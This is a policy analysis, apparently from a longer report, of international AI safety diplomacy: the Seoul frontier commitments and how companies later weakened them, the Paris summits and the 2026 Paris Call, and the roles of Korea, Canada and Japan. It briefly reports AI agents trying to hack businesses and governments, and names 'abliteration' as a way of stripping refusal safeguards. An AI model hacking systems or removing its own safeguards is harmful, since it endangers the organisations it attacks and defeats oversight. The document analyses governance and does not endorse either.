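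The framework has to start with risk assessment, which companies promised to carry out on their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would then set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and give examples. A footnote adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. For each threshold, the company has to describe its safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

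The strongest clause applies when a model reaches a risk threshold. Companies would continue only if they judged that the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk that low. Nothing agreed at Bletchley had come close to a promise to stop. However, each company makes this judgement itself, and no outside body can overrule it.

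The remaining clauses deal with accountability. Companies promised to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. They could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published the changes and the reasons for them.

The text gives the main government role to a company's "home government", that of the country where it is headquartered. Companies would consult their home governments on thresholds where appropriate and share with them, or with other trusted bodies, information too sensitive to publish. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the home government is that of the United States. Britain and Korea had therefore sponsored a text that gave them no claim of their own on American models. When a US official defended the block on British testing in September 2026, he or she relied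 on the distinction between home governments and others, which Britain had accepted at Seoul.

### Who published a framework, and why

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a public list of safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. About a month after the deadline, it listed eleven companies, counting Elon Musk's xAI, which had published a draft. The chipmaker Nvidia published its framework by the end of March 2025, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and still found only twelve developers with one in September 2026.

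Of the other eight, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither is a policy for severe risks from frontier models, so of the two Korean signatories, only Naver met the commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts regularly grade AI companies, recorded no framework from France's Mistral in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline at the Paris summit. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute found that one of them, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had not in 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed.

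The figure of twelve out of twenty overstates what the summit achieved, because some companies had published policies before it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) dates Anthropic's policy to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to May 2024, the month of the summit. Google may have timed its policy for Seoul, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* counts it among the existing frameworks that inspired the commitments. Magic, an American start-up, published its policy in July 2024, before it became a signatory. Judging by these dates, the summit prompted at most the other eight of the twelve.

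For those eight, the timing suggests that the summit prompted the frameworks. Over half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR had counted all twelve by March. Companies that had no policy throughout the first AI boom thus produced one within weeks of the agreed date. The EU's work on a code of practice for the same companies and the example of competitors might explain why Meta or Microsoft eventually wanted a framework, but they explain the cluster around February less well.

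The norm originated with private organisations rather than with Britain and Korea. Alaga and colleagues credit METR with a crucial role in popularising safety frameworks, and three American-owned developers were the first to adopt them. The governments took their wording from the companies, whereas one would expect the reverse if the sponsors had taught the industry something new. The two governments added a public forum, a common list of contents and a deadline. In the terms that Cooper and colleagues use for middle powers, the governments were facilitators and the catalysts were private.

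### What the frameworks leave out

Publishing a safety policy is the easiest of the promises to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the immaturity of the field cannot fully explain the low scores.

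Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was central to the Seoul text. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also avoided a firm commitment to pausing, using phrases like "may consider", and did not make clear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

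Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to develop the standard they apply. They scored what companies wrote down, and few outsiders can tell whether a firm's practices, such as its testing, are better or worse than its documents suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage of compliance checks to the newness of the frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standard external audits.

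### Promises that became weaker

Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, promise by promise. Excluding additions, 230 of 306 significant changes (75 per cent) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. It deleted the figure and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Naver also dropped its aim of evaluating its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold, and replaced it with checks before and after launch.

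The companies also added 173 promises over the same revisions. Their reporting of the changes is more troubling for the Seoul commitments, since they had promised to explain revisions publicly. Where a company published some account of a revision, readers could not fully identify 64 per cent of the significant changes from it, and even by a more generous standard 30 per cent went unmentioned. xAI published no account of four successive revisions. However, Zhu was the only human coder. The others were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully announced a change but agreed far more closely about whether a promise had become weaker.

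Anthropic's pledge to pause went through several versions. In September 2023 the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it became able to build models for which it could not yet follow its own safety procedures. In October 2024, five months after it signed the commitments at Seoul, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when it could not immediately provide the required safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Anthropic's May 2025 policy still contained a narrower pause. If a model in training was as capable as one that needed stricter security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

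Version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, removed that unilateral pause too. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The company said that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and that the whole industry had to address the larger risks together. This argument has some merit, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, but the Seoul clause on stopping has no exception for rivals. Anthropic kept its promise to give reasons for changes, but this change is hard to reconcile with what it had signed.

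The other leading companies moved in the same direction. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI had made some of its requirements depend on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. If each company may relax its policy when another does, the first to do so lets the others follow, and the threshold for "intolerable" risk comes to depend on what competitors tolerate.

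*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no external body could demand a justification for Anthropic's revision of May 2025 or impose consequences for it. Legislators have since created some of that authority. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and justify material changes within thirty days, and it can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to produce a framework. Both measures give legal weight to a kind of document that Seoul helped make standard, but they leave companies much of the freedom to decide what to promise, so a developer that expects to break a promise can still remove it first and publish its reasons.

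### The network of safety institutes

In the Statement of Intent, the governments declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network of safety institutes, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they had agreed to launch one. The American government convened the resulting network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

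The Seoul summit did more to connect national AI safety institutes than to create them. Britain and the United States had announced theirs around the time of Bletchley, and Canada had budgeted C$50 million for its own before the summit. The most likely exception is Korea's institute, which Yoon promoted at the summit and which opened that November.

The members run the same evaluations on the same model, in several languages, and compare the results, because a small change in method can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. An exercise in 2025 extended this joint testing to AI agents. The network can improve tests this way, but it cannot require companies to submit to them. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The British and American institutes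 had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name describes its technical work accurately, and it suits an American administration that dislikes international regulation but still wants reliable measurements.

### Korea's own AI law

South Korea had no general AI law when it asked companies for safety commitments at the Seoul summit. A draft of its AI Basic Act had failed to pass before the summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada called this failure a sobering reminder of how hard it is to turn pledges into action. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

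South Korea's AI Basic Act combines support for the AI industry with duties for developers, much as the Seoul Declaration paired innovation with safety. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The companies had made almost the same commitments at the Seoul summit. The similarity is weak evidence that one text influenced the other, since this language is standard in risk management and Korean legislators were working on the bill before the summit.

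The act also covers foreign companies whose systems affect people in Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. It therefore gives Korea some of the authority over foreign developers that the Seoul text had reserved for home governments. But legislators left out the companies' promise to stop, so the act sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year.

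## France: from the 2025 Paris summit to the 2026 Paris Call

Under the Seoul texts, companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris, and ministers hoped to bring proposals there on the point at which a frontier model's risks become severe. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit, in February 2025, mainly to promote the adoption of AI and investment in it, and the governments' statement set no risk thresholds. In November 2026 he chaired another meeting in Paris, this time on the dangers of frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed its declaration. A host can evidently shift the agenda a long way toward or away from safety, but the US government signed neither Paris text.

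### From "safety" to "action"

France called its meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and organised it with India. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, then an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the new name as a switch from safety to adoption. The main themes were innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability, and wider access to AI, including in poorer countries. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. Caroli thinks the larger scale made consensus much harder but suited France's wish to draw interest and money to its own AI sector.

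The governments' text was a short Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to set up a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and to do more about AI's environmental impact, though without substantial commitments. They also reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel (Cepaz, *Statement at Paris Summit re inclusive AI*, 2025).

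Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces the one paragraph that the signatories devoted to safety. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which in diplomatic English means acknowledging the commitments without endorsing them. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency. The paragraph does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley.

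The companies followed the host's lead. Caroli reports that many of the Seoul signatories had met their commitments by then, but they used the summit to show new products, and none presented its safety framework.

Counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, Caroli counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives 62. Some of the difference probably comes from how each source counts bodies such as the EU and the African Union Commission, which both signed. On any count, Paris had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley.

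### The case for a broader agenda

That breadth is the best argument for what France did. Most countries have no frontier developer, and their citizens mostly encounter AI as workers and customers. At Bletchley, some delegates had complained that disinformation, lost jobs and the distribution of benefits got too little attention, and the Paris statement addressed all three. According to an analysis published by eTrade for all, the statement reinforced attention to jobs and consumer protection and explicitly called for avoiding market concentration. That call applies directly to frontier AI, because a few companies build nearly all of it. Tech Monitor reported that the statement also marked the first formal discussion of AI's energy use at an international forum.

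There is also a tactical argument for focusing on harms such as job loss. Norms do better when the causal chain from an act to a victim is short, and a person who has lost a job to software is easier to point to than the victims of a future loss of control. Macron also spoke in favor of regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, in remarks cited by eWeek.

All this explains France's additions to the agenda better than its omission of severe risks. The Seoul summit had already widened the agenda while keeping those risks on it. France's own ambitions are a likelier reason for the omission. Caroli writes that Macron clearly used the summit to present his country as Europe's leader in AI, and Macron announced over €109 billion in investment commitments. In his speech he defined a European approach by its protection of intellectual property, creativity and children. He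 left out safety, trustworthiness and fundamental rights, which had underpinned EU policy since 2020.

### Two refusals and a speech

The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Alex Norris, a British minister, denied that his country was siding with the United States, but some press reports attributed the refusal to a wish to stay close to Donald Trump. The two explanations are compatible, because the statement contained so little about security that Britain had a respectable reason for a refusal that was also politically convenient.

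Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States in his first speech abroad. He said that America meant to keep its lead in AI and would work with partners, though on its own terms and not with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize" the technology. He warned that hasty legislation could kill AI. He also criticised two EU laws, saying that the Digital Services Act forced American companies into censorship and that the data protection law kept small firms out of the European market. Vance left before the next speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, began. Like him, though, she talked mostly about action and optimism.

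China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not, a reversal from Seoul, where the United States had signed the governments' texts and China had only attended. Signing committed China to very little, because the statement placed almost no demands on frontier developers. Washington objected to several themes that France had added or expanded to attract other states, so the broader agenda gained dozens of signatures but also gave the United States more reasons to withhold its own. A narrower text might have failed too, given Vance's views on regulation, but it would at least have tested whether the new administration objected to safety itself.

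### A missed opportunity

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign a statement it considered extremely vague. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told Deccan Herald that ambiguous pledges were a step backwards for international and technical collaboration. He wanted the summit to turn the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul into a requirement that companies run safety tests before release and share the results.

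No summit could have done that, because a summit declaration cannot bind a company, and the government with authority over most of the companies would not sign even a vague one. Tegmark's more modest complaint, that leaders should at least have addressed the security concerns in the first International AI Safety Report, is harder to answer. Governments had backed the report at Bletchley, and it came out about a week before the summit, but they ignored its contents in the safety paragraph of their statement. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the writing of the report, spent the week at side events, where people did discuss loss of control.

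Some European officials told CSIS that, because the summits had produced so few tangible results, they were considering asking for an end to them so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere.

### Évian, June 2026

France hosted the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains sixteen months later, and by then the companies themselves were asking for rules. On the last day, 17 June 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the leaders, including Trump, for a working lunch. The official theme was still "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), Altman told the leaders that society as a whole had to shape the technology, "not just … the companies building the most capable systems". He asked for an international forum that would set accepted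 standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate.

Amodei and Hassabis reportedly asked in private for a US-led coalition to shape global rules and standards. Amodei's version included structured access to frontier models, trade restrictions on chips and components that would exclude China, and cooperation on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Such a coalition would have reduced the other six members to followers and deliberately excluded China, one of the two critical states. It also needed a willing leader, but according to the same report, the United States opposes multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage.

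Five days earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic's latest models offline under export controls. Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the measure "strictly nationalist". The summit produced no framework for deciding who controls the computing power behind frontier AI and who may use it. Its main result for AI safety diplomacy was a follow-up meeting without Trump.

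### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron chaired that meeting on 9 November 2026, the eve of the Paris Peace Forum, with about fifty participants, many of them on video. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. News reports have confused taking part with signing. ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA* (2026), for instance, says that all fifty or so participants endorsed the declaration.

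The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) identifies the participants as the leaders of eight states besides France, the US Treasury secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, the heads of seven companies, researchers and civil society. The list of signatories is less certain, because two of the signatory governments published different versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is dated 9 November, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) went online the next morning.

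| State or company | Named as taking part | Signed, Canadian list | Signed, Dutch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes (Treasury secretary) | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
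| Sakana AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Domyn, Synthesia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | No | No | No |

The three extra governments on the Dutch list all attended, so either they endorsed the text overnight or the Dutch government mistook participants for signatories. According to the Canadian page, the list "is being updated". The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include the word "verification" among their priorities, while the Canadian text does not, so the Dutch may have worked from a later version. However, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which linked to the French page, still counted six states on the evening of 10 November. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers. Six states are certain, and the other three are unconfirmed.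 Britain's signature would matter most, since Britain had refused the 2025 statement and had not joined the Nordic call for control of frontier AI.

The United States again attended without signing, which counts as "attended" on the four-level scale. It sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent this time, rather than the vice president. China had signed in 2025, the only great power to endorse France's broader agenda, but when France returned to the subject of Bletchley in 2026, China was not listed even among the participants.

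According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to an international response. This is true only in the narrow sense that companies and governments signed the same document in Paris. Sixteen companies had already made such commitments at Seoul, but they and the governments signed separate documents there.

### What the signatories promised

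The preamble lists the earlier work that the Paris Call builds on, including the companies' commitments at Seoul, the Évian meeting and the Nordic call. It does not mention France's own 2025 summit.

The first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods that keep pace with the models. The signatories single out misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also single out growing autonomy and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which could go as far as a loss of control. The safety paragraph of 2025 left out these dangers. The signatories also want the international network of testing institutes to help make results comparable across countries. This partly answers Altman's request at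 Évian for common testing standards, so the companies supplied some of the ideas, as they had before Seoul.

The signatories would share a way of measuring risk but, as Stanciuc points out, they set no limit on that risk. Two governments could therefore run the same test on the same model, get the same result, and still disagree about whether the model should be released.

A public repository of results is the most concrete part of the plan. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared collection. It "could" contain benchmarks, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This would help outsiders, who now struggle to compare companies' claims about their own models. But the signatories did not specify in the text who will host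 the repository or who decides which findings are sensitive, and the most worrying results are the most likely to be left out.

On *outside testing*, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent testers, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives testers little access today could keep doing so without breaking the promise. The developers also do not commit to having outsiders test a model before its release, which was the purpose of the plan on the second day at Bletchley.

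In a stricter sentence before these promises, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The sentence does not specify which authorities are competent, which may be why both governments and companies could sign. If only authorities in a developer's home country qualify, middle powers gain no more say over American models than they had under the Seoul text. If authorities in any country where people use the model also qualify, France and Canada could set standards that OpenAI has promised to obey.

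In the promise on *shutdown mechanisms*, developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models, including during training and internal use. Covering models before release matters because agents have already tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. But the companies promise only to be able to stop a model. At Seoul they had promised to stop if they could not keep the risk below their own threshold, though several later weakened that pledge.

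The duty also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For these, developers merely "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards. The text mentions "abliteration", an edit to the weights that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers go a little further on internal governance and commit to working on a clear structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, but they only "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

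On incident reporting, the heading describes all signatories as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information, among companies, among governments or between the two, about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A working alert system would need a requirement to report particular kinds of incident within a set number of hours, and the text contains none.

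Governments commit to offering *whistleblowers*, whether employees or others, secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is one of the few promises that middle powers can keep without anyone else's permission. However, most people who build frontier models work in the United States or China. A channel in Paris or Helsinki can pass on a Californian engineer's warning but can do little to stop the engineer from being fired.

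*Liability* gets the weakest treatment. Policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, partly to give companies legal certainty. They do not say whether a developer should pay when someone else misuses its model, or which country's courts should hear the case.

None of these commitments has a deadline or a penalty for ignoring it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) identifies the same gap in the Élysée's communiqué. The lack of a deadline is the more serious omission, because a signatory that has done nothing after a year can still say that the work continues. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, but their deadline at least showed who was late.

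### Reactions, and how far France has returned

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Call lacked means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but objected that voluntary pledges had already failed and would fail again unless regulators followed them up. The record of the Seoul frameworks mostly supports him, although California and the EU have since built on those frameworks. A legislature could similarly borrow the Paris Call's reporting or whistleblower provisions.

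Participating governments have interpreted the Paris Call differently. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, confirmed his support and welcomed the presence of business leaders. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, again pointed to his country's coming G20 presidency, for which he has also announced a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four guardrails, which include human control, prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers. These overlap heavily with the Paris commitments, so Britain may bring the French text into the G20 under another name. But the ideas are now standard, and the overlap alone doesn't show that Burnham took them from Macron.

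Macron still favours acceleration. At the Adopt AI conference in 2026, again in the Grand Palais, he urged companies to adopt AI as fast as possible and said that Europe had no choice but to be in the race, as Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reports. He seems to regard safety as a condition of adoption, and the Paris Call likewise aims to lay the foundations "for safe adoption".

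In an interview with Les Echos, summarised in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron also said that companies would accept the principle of auditing and certifying models before children use them. That promise belongs to a separate charter, which OpenAI and Anthropic are among those expected to sign. It is stricter than anything in the Paris Call on models that might help to make a weapon.

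Macron told Les Echos that this was the beginning of frontier AI regulation. He said France would promote a European law and push the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same. The EU would have to adopt that law, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that the list of participants on 9 November included no official EU representative.

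## Canada and Japan: drafting principles through the G7

Canada and Japan have done most of their drafting on AI through the G7, a far smaller group than the one France assembled in 2025. Its members are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Canada used its presidency in 2018 to start what became the Global Partnership on AI, in which experts advise governments. In 2023 Japan used its presidency to produce principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and dozens of organisations have since published reports on how they follow the code.

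### What a small club offers, and what it leaves out

The G7 presidency rotates every year, so each member regularly sets the agenda and writes first drafts. Membership also improves a middle power's bargaining position. Carney (2026) argued in *Davos 2026* that a country that negotiates with a hegemon only one to one does so "from weakness". In the G7, six middle powers can agree on a text among themselves before negotiating with the United States, which has authority over nearly all the leading Western developers.

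However, the G7 works by consensus, so the United States can veto any sentence it dislikes. Canada accepts this to keep the United States involved. It avoided that constraint with its landmine treaty, but the United States did not join. Even after agreeing to a G7 text, the United States can withdraw its support. Within hours of the 2018 summit at Charlevoix in Quebec, President Trump withdrew his endorsement of the leaders' communiqué in a tweet.

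Neither China, the other critical state, nor any poor country belongs to the G7. The sponsors can ask these states to support a finished text, but by then it is too late for them to shape its contents. A G7 draft can therefore quickly become the common position of rich democracies, while governments elsewhere have some reason to see it as a norm written by others.

### The Global Partnership on AI

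The leaders at Charlevoix also endorsed a Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, a list of promises about human-centred AI, skills and investment. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an international panel on AI, which was meant to do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. The United States was the only G7 member to hold out. Officials in the first Trump administration feared that the panel would burden American companies with bureaucracy. They agreed to join in May 2020, arguing that democracies needed to counter China's use of AI.

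The body opened the next month as the Global Partnership on AI, with fifteen members, including India, Mexico and South Korea. Canada and France had brought in the United States, but the partnership never gained the standing of a scientific panel. Britain took up a similar idea at Bletchley with Bengio's report.

The partnership's experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them. Their work included recommendations for governments on AI and climate change, and studies of data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it concerns. The papers were useful, but no member had to act on them, and governments weren't in a hurry to settle the subjects they covered.

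The partnership probably lost momentum for several reasons. Its work overlapped with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares and coordinates its members' policies, which had its own AI principles and committees of officials. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, leaders wanted a common position on the most capable models. They took that question to the Hiroshima Process and to Bletchley, where ministers and company executives dealt with it themselves. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and kept the partnership's name for the combined body.

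The OECD lists many tasks for the merged partnership, including data on computing capacity, a policy toolkit for governments and research on AI in agriculture. Another is to get more organisations to report under Japan's code of conduct, so the institution that Canada founded now works partly to promote a Japanese text.

When Canada chaired the G7 again in 2025, the leaders issued a statement at Kananaskis, Alberta, called "AI for Prosperity", which dealt mainly with the adoption of AI, especially by governments and small businesses. This matched Canada's domestic policy, where Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, talked of "cranking up our commercialisation", as cited by the Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work.

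### Carney's speech at Davos

On 20 January 2026, Prime Minister Carney told the World Economic Forum that the old international order was not coming back. He said that great powers now used tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that countries like Canada should stop pretending otherwise. He borrowed an example from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president, of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan he doesn't believe in his shop window every morning to avoid trouble. Carney said that middle powers had kept a similar sign in their own window and should take it down. He proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems.

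Carney devoted one sentence to AI policy, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.) His worry was dependence on whoever owns the computers and sets the terms on which Canadians may use them. He did not mention the dangers of frontier models. He was a norm entrepreneur in that he promoted a standard of behaviour, but the standard concerned how middle powers should deal with great powers, not how anyone should build AI.

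Most of what followed was also about dependence. Canada and Germany issued a joint declaration of intent and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good*. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses Carney's phrase about hegemons to argue that Britain and Canada should put AI to practical use faster. There was less activity on safety. At the June 2026 meeting in Ottawa on the International AI Safety Report, one policy adviser said the speech had led to little meaningful follow-up, BetaKit reported.

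### A Canadian-led safety coalition?

Before Carney spoke, others had wanted Canada to lead on AI safety. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio said that Canada should join like-minded democracies in building and regulating AI or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies (Hemmadi, 2025). *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, a white paper from the non-profit AIGS Canada, says that smarter-than-human AI could arrive within one to three years and that Canada's only option is a global solution, which the country is well placed to lead.

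Speakers at the Ottawa meeting proposed an independent authority over AI companies. The adviser who doubted that Canada could do much alone saw this as a reason to build a coalition, since middle powers together might gain enough leverage for a call for a pause to matter. An advocate who had just been to California claimed that people working on frontier models there hoped middle powers would "step up to the plate", because they did not consider the American government a good-faith actor. This claim is second-hand, and its sources are anonymous. Even if it is true, these employees do not decide where their companies build or whom they obey.

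The day after the Ottawa meeting, Carney was at the Évian summit, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a coalition led by the United States. Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, according to a CNBC report relayed by BetaKit. He had warned at Davos about having to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers. The proposal would put a hegemon in charge, and Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler.

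If the report is accurate, he may have been realistic. Washington had just shown that it could take a frontier model offline, which no middle power can do. Variable geometry also lets a country join one coalition with the United States and another without it. Canada signed the Paris Call five months later, although the United States did not. But this flexibility makes Canada a less convincing leader for an independent authority, because its partners can't tell which coalition it would choose if Washington objected to one of them.

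More modest proposals avoid this difficulty. Ivey Business School's *Canada's AI strategy will depend on sovereignty and smart partnerships* reports a suggestion that Canada place more experts on the international committees that write technical standards, where it could act with Japan, South Korea and EU members. This would not give Canada control over frontier models, but companies often have to follow such standards. An article in Just Security expresses doubt that any of these countries can do much about the most extreme danger, artificial general intelligence, because they have little control over it.

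### A sponsor without a law

Canada tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, a wider privacy bill. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, blames years of controversy over a consultation that industry dominated and that excluded civil society and workers. The centre pointed out that Canada still had no functioning AI law when its AI minister went to the India summit in early 2026. It calls this the "central contradiction" of the middle powers' moment: the countries best placed to offer an alternative to the AI race have not yet shown that they can govern AI at home.

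Canada's new national AI strategy has drawn criticism. In Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*, Maroussia Lévesque, who studies AI governance at Harvard, said the strategy left "people on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected". In *Think twice*, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives objects to the strategy's statement that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" if the country is to thrive. Just Security praises the strategy for moving towards the principle that law should also bind the state when it governs AI, but concedes that the strategy does not address many of the more serious risks.

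How much the lack of an AI law weakens Canada abroad depends on what Canada is asking for. A Canadian statute could not have stopped a training run in California, and a government can sensibly call for testing in other countries before it has settled its own privacy rules. But South Korea has shown that a middle power can write duties for foreign developers into domestic law, even if the fines are small. Carney also said at Davos that middle powers should build what they claim to believe in "rather than waiting for the old order to be restored", which makes Canada's lack of a law awkward.

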